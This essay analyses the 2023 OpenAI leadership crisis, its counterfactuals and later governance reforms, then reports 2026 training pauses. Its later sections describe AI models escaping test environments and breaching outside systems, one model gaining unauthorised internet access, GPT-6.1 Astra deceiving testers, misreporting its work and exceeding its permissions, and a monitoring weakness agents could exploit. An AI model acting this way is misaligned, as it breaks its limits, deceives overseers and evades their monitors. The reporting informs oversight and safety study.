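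It is less clear what would have happened to the models. If every researcher at OpenAI had lost two full weeks of work, the lost progress would be worth about half a point on Epoch's index at the later rate of 14 points a year, and less at the slower rate of early 2024. Epoch's margin of error for o1 runs from 140.1 to 147.9 points, which covers more than six months of progress. A delay of two weeks, or even two months, would not show up in such data.

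Release dates are exact, unlike scores, but we cannot compare them with the dates OpenAI planned before the crisis. An internal schedule from October 2023 would be better evidence than any index, but OpenAI has not published one. The available evidence shows no visible lasting effect on the pace of AI capabilities. This does not rule out an effect, but a large one is unlikely because OpenAI kept releasing models at its usual pace, retook the lead within six weeks of losing it to Claude 3 Opus, and was first to release a reasoning model.

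Without the crisis, the old board would also have stayed in place. Four directors who distrusted Altman could still have removed him, at least until the board filled its empty seats, and they might have used that threat to demand more testing before the release of o1. Their record gives little reason to expect this, since they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But the failed dismissal could have sped up OpenAI by removing this threat, and the effect would not be detectable from the release dates or the index.

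### If Shear had stayed and most of the staff with him

Emmett Shear was the only person in the crisis who had publicly called for slower AI development and then briefly ran a frontier company. In a podcast interview in the summer of 2023, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe between 5% and 50%. In September he wrote on Twitter that he favoured slowing down but not a complete pause. He suggested that if AI development was moving at a speed of ten, one or two would be better.

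Shear sounded different once he took office. In his first public statement, on 20 November, he wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for "commercializing our awesome models". His plan for the first 30 days was to hire an independent investigator, talk to employees, investors and customers, and rebuild the management team. It did not mention slower training or fewer releases. He may have been trying to calm a staff that was about to leave, so the statement is weak evidence of what he would have done a year later. When Altman returned, Shear said he was pleased with the result and called it the path that maximised safety while doing right by everyone involved.

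If the staff had accepted Shear, OpenAI would still have been without Altman, Brockman and a few senior researchers. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who resigned on Friday, had led the work on Q*, according to press reports, so their loss would have hurt the reasoning models in particular. The pending share sale would probably have collapsed, and Shear would have had to raise money for computing power from investors who had just lost a great deal on paper.

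He would probably have kept the computing power OpenAI already had, at least at first. In the message announcing Altman's move to Microsoft, Nadella also wrote that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear. Microsoft needed OpenAI's models for its products and had no interest in cutting off OpenAI's computing power before it could replace them. But it would have had less and less reason to keep supplying OpenAI as Altman's new team made progress.

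Even if Shear had been determined to slow AI, he could have slowed only OpenAI. If he had cut its speed to a fifth, as his tweet proposed for the whole field, the frontier would have lost at most OpenAI's contribution, which was about four months in the period up to o1 by the calculation above. He would also have needed the staff's cooperation, and they had rejected him before he changed anything. Researchers who wanted to work faster had an offer from Microsoft, so OpenAI would probably soon have shrunk if Shear had slowed it.

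A slowdown at OpenAI under Shear would have resembled the ending of *AI 2027* in which the Oversight Committee votes to slow down. In that ending, OpenBrain has time to build a safer model because the President's government takes computing power from its American rivals and sabotages its Chinese rival. Shear would have had no such help from the government, and Google and Anthropic would have kept developing their models.

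### If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft

The employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and for a day this seemed the most likely outcome. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's models and owned the machines they ran on, so the people and the computing power would have stayed together under Altman, without a nonprofit board.

The move would still have taken time. Several hundred people cannot change employers in a day, and those without American citizenship would have needed new visas. Microsoft's licence might have let it use OpenAI's models, but the new team would have had to work out which code, data and unfinished experiments it could legally take. The old board would still have controlled OpenAI and might have sued. Microsoft would also have had to decide who kept ChatGPT running, since it belonged to OpenAI and had around 100 million weekly users.

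The gap between models would therefore probably have been some months, and possibly longer if legal disputes had held up the work. The calculation for a world without OpenAI overstates the delay in this case, because the staff would have kept building models. If setting up the new team had taken three months and everything else had gone as it did, o1-preview would have come out in December 2024 instead of September, still before DeepSeek-R1.

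Not everyone would have gone to Microsoft. Some researchers had joined OpenAI because it was a small company with an unusual mission, and Google, xAI and Anthropic would all have tried to hire them. Losing them could have slowed Altman's team and sped up its rivals. Knowledge about reasoning models, which OpenAI kept secret for most of 2024, would probably have spread sooner, and overall progress at the frontier might have been delayed very little.

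In the longer run Microsoft might even have been faster. It could pay for datacentres out of its own profits, whereas OpenAI had to persuade new investors every year or two. On the other hand, large companies tend to be slower to release risky products. Google had a chatbot in 2022 but released it only in response to ChatGPT. These effects on the pace of capabilities roughly cancel out, or at least nobody has evidence that they don't. The outcome would have been clearly worse for anyone who wanted a nonprofit to be able to stop a dangerous model.

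### If OpenAI had merged with Anthropic

Of the counterfactuals, the participants disagree most about the proposed merger with Anthropic. According to press reports, Amodei rejected both the merger and the board's proposal that he replace Altman as CEO. Sutskever recalled in his testimony that Anthropic liked the idea of a merger but saw practical obstacles. He also said that the other directors were much more open to it than he was, and that Toner was the most supportive.

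These accounts are more compatible than they seem, since Amodei could have been interested during the call and declined after thinking about the obstacles. It is still unclear who made the first approach. This matters for judging the board, because if it had planned a merger before dismissing Altman, it would have had a motive it never disclosed. Sutskever's testimony does not support this. He testified that the call took place on the weekend after the dismissal, when the directors were looking for any way to resolve the crisis.

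OpenAI's 2018 charter gave the directors some reason to consider the idea. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. Anthropic was not close to AGI in 2023, so the promise did not strictly apply. But the charter shows that OpenAI's founders thought the mission might require giving up the race.

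A merger would have faced serious obstacles. Amazon had agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and to be its main cloud provider, and Google had invested as well. OpenAI was bound to Microsoft. The merged company would have depended on three competitors for its money and chips, each with rights it would not have given up easily, and competition authorities would have wanted to examine the deal.

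The staff were the greatest obstacle to the merger. They had threatened to leave because Altman was gone, and many would probably not have stayed to work for a rival's leaders. Amodei would probably have received OpenAI's name, its models and a small part of its workforce, while the rest followed Altman. The outcome would have been the Microsoft scenario, except with a larger Anthropic.

If OpenAI had merged with Anthropic and its staff had stayed, two of the three or four leading AI companies would have become one, with more researchers than either had alone and less reason to hurry. It is hard to say whether the merged company would have hurried less. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and less than a year later its Claude 3 Opus had the highest score in the world. Competition with OpenAI surely contributed to that, and a merger would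 have ended it, but the merged company would still have had to compete with Google.

The table of scores can also be used to calculate the delays in the extreme case where a merged company released nothing. Without Claude 3 Opus, the first model to beat GPT-4 would have been Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, 75 days later. Without any releases from OpenAI or Anthropic, the first models to reach 130 points would have been Google's updated Gemini models on 24 September, 96 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The waits for a rival to pass o1-preview and o1 do not change, because the first rivals to do so came from DeepSeek and Google.

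## What the crisis changed in people, companies and oversight

The crisis had no visible lasting effect on OpenAI's models, but it may have changed who works at the company and what its directors can decide. Much else happened at OpenAI in the following three years, so the five days in November 2023 may not explain every later change. This section calls a change's link to the crisis strong if a document or participant connects the two, or if the change could hardly have happened without the crisis. A link is plausible if the timing and motives fit but another cause would have been enough. It is weak if the change began before the crisis or has a better-documented cause.

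### Sutskever and Murati

Ilya Sutskever lost his board seat in the agreement that reinstated Altman. Altman wrote at the time that he felt no ill will towards him and that they were discussing how Sutskever could keep working at OpenAI. Sutskever then almost disappeared from public view, and on 14 May 2024 he announced he was leaving. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. They said the company would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing until it was finished.

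Sutskever's departure is strongly linked to the crisis. He had tried to remove Altman as chief executive, failed, and then had to work for him. He left six months after the failed attempt. Without the crisis, he might still have left eventually, since he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, but probably not so soon.

Mira Murati's case is less clear. She resigned on 25 September 2024, ten months after the crisis and on the same day as two senior research leaders, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. In February 2025 she announced Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that hired many of her former OpenAI colleagues. Within months investors valued it at about $12 billion.

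She had complained about Altman's management in writing more than a year before the crisis, so she already had reasons to leave. The crisis may have given her another, because press reports in early 2024 revealed her part in the directors' case against Altman while she still worked for him. But investors were offering former OpenAI executives very large sums, which could have tempted her to leave even if the board had not fired Altman.

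### The Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the crisis. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, which aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total compute had doubled, the company could have kept its promise while giving the team only 10%.

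Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to 20%, citing people familiar with it.

The crisis plausibly contributed to the end of the team by leaving nobody on it with access to the board. Until November 2023, one of the team's leaders was also the chief scientist and a director, and could take a dispute over compute to the board.

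The link between the crisis and the missing compute is weak. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, and a company with a very popular chatbot has other uses for its chips. Researchers, including the founders of Anthropic, had also left OpenAI over safety long before the crisis. Altman has offered an explanation that doesn't involve the crisis. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him telling The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety.

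OpenAI kept closing such teams long after the crisis. The critics behind the website *OpenAI Report Card* count four closures in about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and, shortly before a serious security incident in July 2026, Preparedness. The later closures are hard to blame on the 2023 crisis, and they make it more likely that OpenAI would eventually have closed Superalignment even without it.

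### A new board and a safety committee

The new board is the change most strongly linked to the crisis, because the agreement of 21 November 2023 created it. In March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, Altman regained his seat and three outsiders joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the delivery company Instacart. The board also tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and set up a whistleblower hotline.

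Brockman did not return to the board. In 2023, three of the six directors worked at OpenAI. In the autumn of 2026, Altman was the only one of eleven who did, and D'Angelo was the only other director left from the time of the crisis.

OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman was a member at first, which drew criticism because the committee was supposed to check his own company's work. He left it in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI also announced that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved.

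The committee is the closest OpenAI has come to the Safety Board that Altman proposed in 2015. Its link to the crisis is plausible but indirect. The more immediate cause of its creation was the resignations of May 2024 and the criticism that followed, and of those resignations only Sutskever's is clearly connected to the events of November 2023.

### The restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit would have kept shares and run charitable projects. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

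The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan because both supervise charities, and OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. After talks with both offices, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May that the nonprofit would remain in control after all. In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object, on conditions OpenAI accepted in writing.

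Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that Altman's removal and return "kicked off" the effort to restructure. The timing of California's investigation fits that account. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the investigation had lasted a year and a half, so it must have begun around the spring of 2024, a few months after Altman's return. Investors also had a motive to restructure, since four people who owed them no duty had nearly wiped out their stakes.

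But OpenAI says it needed the new structure to raise capital, and its need for capital would have grown even without the crisis. Investors were unlikely to provide much larger sums while OpenAI capped their returns. The need for capital and the crisis overlap as explanations, because an investor asked for several billion dollars would want to know whether November 2023 could happen again. The crisis therefore plausibly contributed to the restructuring, though it may only have made it happen sooner. Its link to the attorneys general's conditions is less direct, because Jennings opened her review in October 2024 in response to the planned conversion.

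The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, in the new company, OpenAI Group. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing the New York Times, put the Foundation's assets at $167 billion by December 2026. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, worries in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that this reward gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

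In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the cap and its right to govern AGI. Under the old terms, the directors could have kept AGI off the market. Not For Private Gain points out that the new terms removed that option, leaving the directors only their general powers over safety and over who sits on the company's board.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive

The table compares the rules in November 2023 with those in the autumn of 2026.

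| Power | November 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the chief executive | A majority of the nonprofit's directors, or four of six | Two-thirds of the company's outside directors, or six of eight |
| Choosing the directors who control the company | The nonprofit's directors | The Foundation's directors |
| Removing those directors | The nonprofit's directors | The Foundation's directors, or two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, within limits |
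| Stopping a release | The board, if it heard about the release in time | The Safety and Security Committee |

The two-thirds rule became public during *Musk v. Altman*. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI adopted it in October 2025, citing court documents from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. Only directors who are not employees count toward the two-thirds. The board has eight members besides Altman, so six must agree to dismiss him, and any three can block his dismissal. Under a simple majority of all nine members, five could dismiss him even if he voted for himself.

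Shopifreaks describes the change as making Altman harder to fire. That is true with the present board, but the same rule would have made him easier to fire in 2023. Only three of the six directors were not employees then, so a two-thirds majority of them would have been two votes. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have dismissed Altman without Sutskever. How well the rule protects a chief executive therefore depends on who the outside directors are and how many of them agree with him.

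The Foundation could also get around the rule, because it alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Suppose four of the eight outside directors want to dismiss Altman and four don't, so the vote on the company's board fails. Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a director in September 2026, sit only on the Foundation's board. If they sided with the four, the group would hold six of that board's eleven seats. If the Foundation still decides by simple majority, as the nonprofit did in 2023, the six could replace two of the opponents on the company's board with people who agree with them, and a second vote to dismiss Altman would succeed.

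This indirect route resembles the one the old bylaws allowed in 2023, but it would take longer and be harder to keep secret because someone would have to find new directors. People who serve on both boards would also have to act against colleagues they serve with on both.

Shareholders now have a say in removing directors, which they did not have in 2023. Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board within twelve months. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. If every share carries one vote, their combined 74% was enough to remove directors without the Foundation, but only if nearly all of them agreed. They still can't choose the replacements, but investors who want to protect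 a chief executive now have a legal means of pressure, whereas in 2023 Thrive and Microsoft had to rely on money and jobs.

No published document explains why OpenAI adopted the two-thirds rule. The rule blocks the method the directors used in 2023, so a link to the crisis is at least plausible.

### Who can stop a release

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI confirms that the Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, but they may also weigh shareholders' financial interests in other decisions.

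This goes well beyond the rules of 2023, when nobody had to ask the board before a release. Under the memorandum, the committee has an effective right to approve the company's safety decisions. Kolter may attend all of the company's board meetings and must receive whatever its directors receive. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays.

The limits of the committee's power are less clear. The memorandum mentions halting releases but not training runs. The committee's oversight covers "model development and deployment", which could include training. The details are in a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the company, neither of which OpenAI has published. A committee that can stop only releases could not stop a model like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which does its damage inside the company before its release.

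The committee also has to know what is happening inside the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money. The committee's members are part-time directors, as Toner and McCauley were. Kolter's right to see the company board's papers helps him only if OpenAI's managers include the important information in them.

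The attorneys general add an outside check. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a change in the company's mission. Senior executives must be available to meet the office every quarter, and a San Francisco court settles any dispute. Neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI's employees and investors could pressure a board into resigning over a weekend, but they can't put comparable pressure on an elected official.

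Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the suit also names the Foundation, and that an OpenAI spokesman accused the state of singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has tested the allegations. They rest on California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, so the state could probably have brought such a case without the 2025 agreement or the crisis.

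### What *Musk v. Altman* settled

Elon Musk asked a court for much of what the old board had failed to achieve. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their positions and about $130 billion paid to the nonprofit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. A court order removing them would have been much harder to reverse than the board's vote, because employees could not have overturned it by signing a letter.

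On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure by becoming a for-profit corporation (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Law describes the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

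The verdict left Altman in his job and the restructuring in place, but it did not establish that the restructuring was lawful or that the Foundation really controls the company. The conditions OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general therefore matter more for control than the verdict. The outcome also does not protect OpenAI from other plaintiffs, because the jury's finding concerned when Musk sued.

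### Two readings of the new structure

Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that Helen Toner answered "of course" when asked on The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026 whether she would vote the same way again. She said the directors had known the decision would be painful. But she does not present a board's power to dismiss an executive as sufficient protection. She said we are in a bad position if our hopes depend on one trustworthy person, and argued for other structures that involve more people.

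Her other interviews suggest which structures she has in mind. In the Swiss broadcaster SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said that hardly anyone controls the AI companies, and called for them to disclose how they make decisions and let in independent auditors. In a 2026 radio interview, WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, she said that all the leading companies are in a race and asked whether the public can trust them to be careful when a competitor is close behind. On this view, the nonprofit's check on OpenAI failed in 2023, and a better board at one company would not have been enough.

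Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen goes further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The crisis is an exception, since the nonprofit's directors tried to impose their judgment, though they lost. Kolter's testimony about the two delays, given seven months after Weissman spoke, is another exception.

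OpenAI claims to have the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Its description of the new structure does not mention the November 2023 crisis, but someone could credit the crisis with three improvements: the board is larger, a committee has written authority over releases, and two attorneys general can hold the Foundation to its promises. The board, at least, would hardly have grown as it did without the crisis.

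The disagreement is partly about two different powers, dismissing the chief executive and stopping a release. The reforms have done little to prevent a dismissal from being reversed, since OpenAI's staff could still threaten to leave and shareholders have gained votes. Employees and investors have less reason to revolt over a delayed release, which harms them far less than losing their chief executive and a share sale in the same weekend. Kolter testified that the committee had met no resistance when it used its authority. The directors are probably better able to stop a release than their predecessors were.

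They may also be less willing to use it. The three independent directors of 2023 had no financial stake in OpenAI, whereas nine of today's eleven also owe duties to a company that must consider its investors. Not For Private Gain notes that the two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. A director with such ties has more to lose from a long delay in releasing a model than Toner or McCauley did, though this doesn't prove that the director would let a dangerous model through.

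## Decisions in 2026 that stopped training runs and releases

OpenAI's directors voted in 2023 on who should run the company. In 2026 people at OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide whether to keep training or releasing particular AI systems, which is much closer to the question the Oversight Committee faces in *AI 2027*. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic also paused some of its work. Nobody forced either company to reverse these decisions, though the pauses lasted only days or weeks.

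| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A security incident in July and test results for the model Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The same | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | More than two weeks, until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Probably its own security incidents | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
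| OpenAI, September | A research model's unauthorised internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | Test results for GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's release | Open-ended |

### The August pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down. In July, some of the company's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Astra played no part in the July incident.

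"Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which links a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

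OpenAI had already stopped some work straight after the July incident. It stopped running frontier models on its research machines if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and it reviewed each project before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI gave no dates for the pause but described it in the past tense on 18 August, so it had probably ended before the public heard of it.

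OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer because it first wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear how far the run had got before the hold.

OpenAI wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research". It moved safety and alignment projects to more secure machines first. According to Business Today, Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in November that OpenAI had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint so that the engineers could work on securing its systems.

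### Anthropic's pauses

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations (tests of a model's hacking ability) and paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

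Anthropic's pause was probably a response to its own models' behaviour. In late July, according to Anadolu Agency, the company had reported that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured cyber tests. If the pause had already lasted several weeks by the end of August, it was under way when Anthropic explained why it did not need one. These positions are compatible only if Anthropic distinguished closing some risky environments from stopping RL on its newest models.

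### Eleven days in September

On 20 September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and then stopped more work than it had in August. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed both RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, so it must have stopped both. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, describes a pause in training on tasks that involve external tools. Such a pause would not cover the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

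The press reported the pause within about a week, but OpenAI did not announce its end until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, outsiders could easily have thought training was still on hold.

OpenAI used the eleven days to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from the research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired before restarting training with internet access blocked. It said the agents had found no easy route to the internet that they could have hidden from its monitors.

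METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that during a pilot review earlier in the year they had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

The committee in *AI 2027* also uses its slowdown to order tests, but they examine Agent-4's goals, while OpenAI's tests in September mainly checked whether its models could escape. A company can fix a configuration error in days, but OpenBrain has to replace its model.

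### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

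Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date and had stressed that it stayed within its permissions. In a test modelled on the July incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The version after GPT-6 Astra was worse at staying within its permissions.

OpenAI had released two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports, and a spokesperson promised more soon. OpenAI could release both during the September pause because a company can stop training and still sell models it has already trained.

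Shelving a release restricts a model less than the fictional vote to slow down does. After that vote, OpenBrain eventually stops using Agent-4 inside the company, where the model is designing its successor. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, and Jain said the bar was extremely high for models the company ships to users. But a model that exceeds its permissions could also do so in the company's own research environments, where the incidents of July and September both began.

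### Who made the decisions

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's management made all of these decisions. Altman announced the August pause himself, writing that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted on its own. Jain explained the shelving.

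In its posts of 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI mentions neither the board nor the Safety and Security Committee, the directors' committee that can halt a release. The committee may have approved the decisions in private, but there is no public evidence that it took part in any of them or that managers bypassed it. So we still don't know what would happen if the committee wanted to stop a model and the managers wanted to go ahead.

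One written rule that did play a part was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which now requires the company to assess its models during development. The founders had planned a check on dangerous releases, but the bylaws never included it. OpenAI wrote the framework, runs the tests and judges the results itself. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) wrote in late July that several outside experts had thought the Hugging Face incident might already have crossed the critical threshold, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Nine days later, it reported that its model Astra might have reached that threshold.

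Accounts also differ on who judges the risks of OpenAI's models. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved the central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed severe risks. A spokesperson denied this and said that research leaders for each kind of risk now report to Jain. The two accounts may differ mostly in wording, since a team whose members work in separate fields under one manager could fit either description.

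Since August OpenAI has also let much smaller groups make some decisions. Automated monitors watch its most capable models during RL training and tests with tools, and alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenBrain's leaders, by contrast, carry on despite repeated alarms about Agent-4. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

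### Why nobody reversed them

The managers who made these decisions also direct OpenAI's researchers. Pausing a training run requires the cooperation of far fewer people than the directors needed in 2023, when hundreds of employees had to accept a new chief executive. The managers also had test results and published some of them, so employees and investors did not have to guess at the reasons, as they did after Altman's dismissal.

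Nobody's job or shares depended on an immediate reversal either. A researcher whose run had stopped could work on something else for a few weeks, and investors still owned part of a company with its leaders and staff in place. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A long delay might have hurt the sale of their shares, though perhaps less than another break-in would have.

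Many employees wanted more caution anyway. Dan Shipper, who runs a company called Every, described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Shipper does not work at an AI lab, so his account is secondhand, but Jakub Pachocki's writing supports it. Pachocki, who resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023 and is now OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he hoped "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the companies agreed on shared safety standards.

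These decisions were also easy to stick to. OpenAI set the conditions for restarting its own training and met them within weeks. Pausing a run for six months while a competitor released better models would have been much harder, and neither company has tried it. We also hear only about the pauses that managers agreed to, and would probably never know if they had refused an employee's or director's request for a longer one.

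### Rivals, releases and the index

The August pause doesn't seem to have slowed OpenAI's competitors. Axios observed the next day that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and Anthropic's own incidents explain its pauses better than OpenAI's example does. In September, Altman told employees that OpenAI might slow down with several other labs, but that some labs might not agree.

Hajdari (2026) wrote in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that China had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. Her article appeared in July, before OpenAI announced any pause in training, so it describes China's intentions rather than its response. It does show how little room an American company had to slow down, since in March 2026 the leading American model was only 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one in Stanford University's AI Index.

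OpenAI delayed its own releases by weeks at most. On 7 August it found that GPT-6 Astra might be critical, and it released the model 27 days later, on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quoted Brockman that day calling it a "generational leap". Unless OpenAI had planned to release Astra before 7 August, the finding could have delayed it by no more than 27 days.

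The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no slowdown, but it would be very unlikely to detect one this small. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra 167 points, 17 more than GPT-5 had thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 a year that Epoch finds for the frontier since September 2024. The two pauses with known lengths total 25 days, and they stopped only some of the work at one company. Even if all progress at the frontier had stopped for 25 days, the best score would have been only about one point lower, which is well within the index's margin of error.

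Most of Astra's training also came before the pauses. OpenAI was holding back the large RL run for future versions of Astra, so any delay would show up in those versions' scores. It also shelved its next planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which might have raised the best score on the index in October. If so, shelving it affected what the public could use more than either training pause did, at least until OpenAI or a competitor released something as good.

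### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, three weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Hajdari counted more than 1,100 signatures, and Nolan, writing on 29 July, counted more than 1,200. The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

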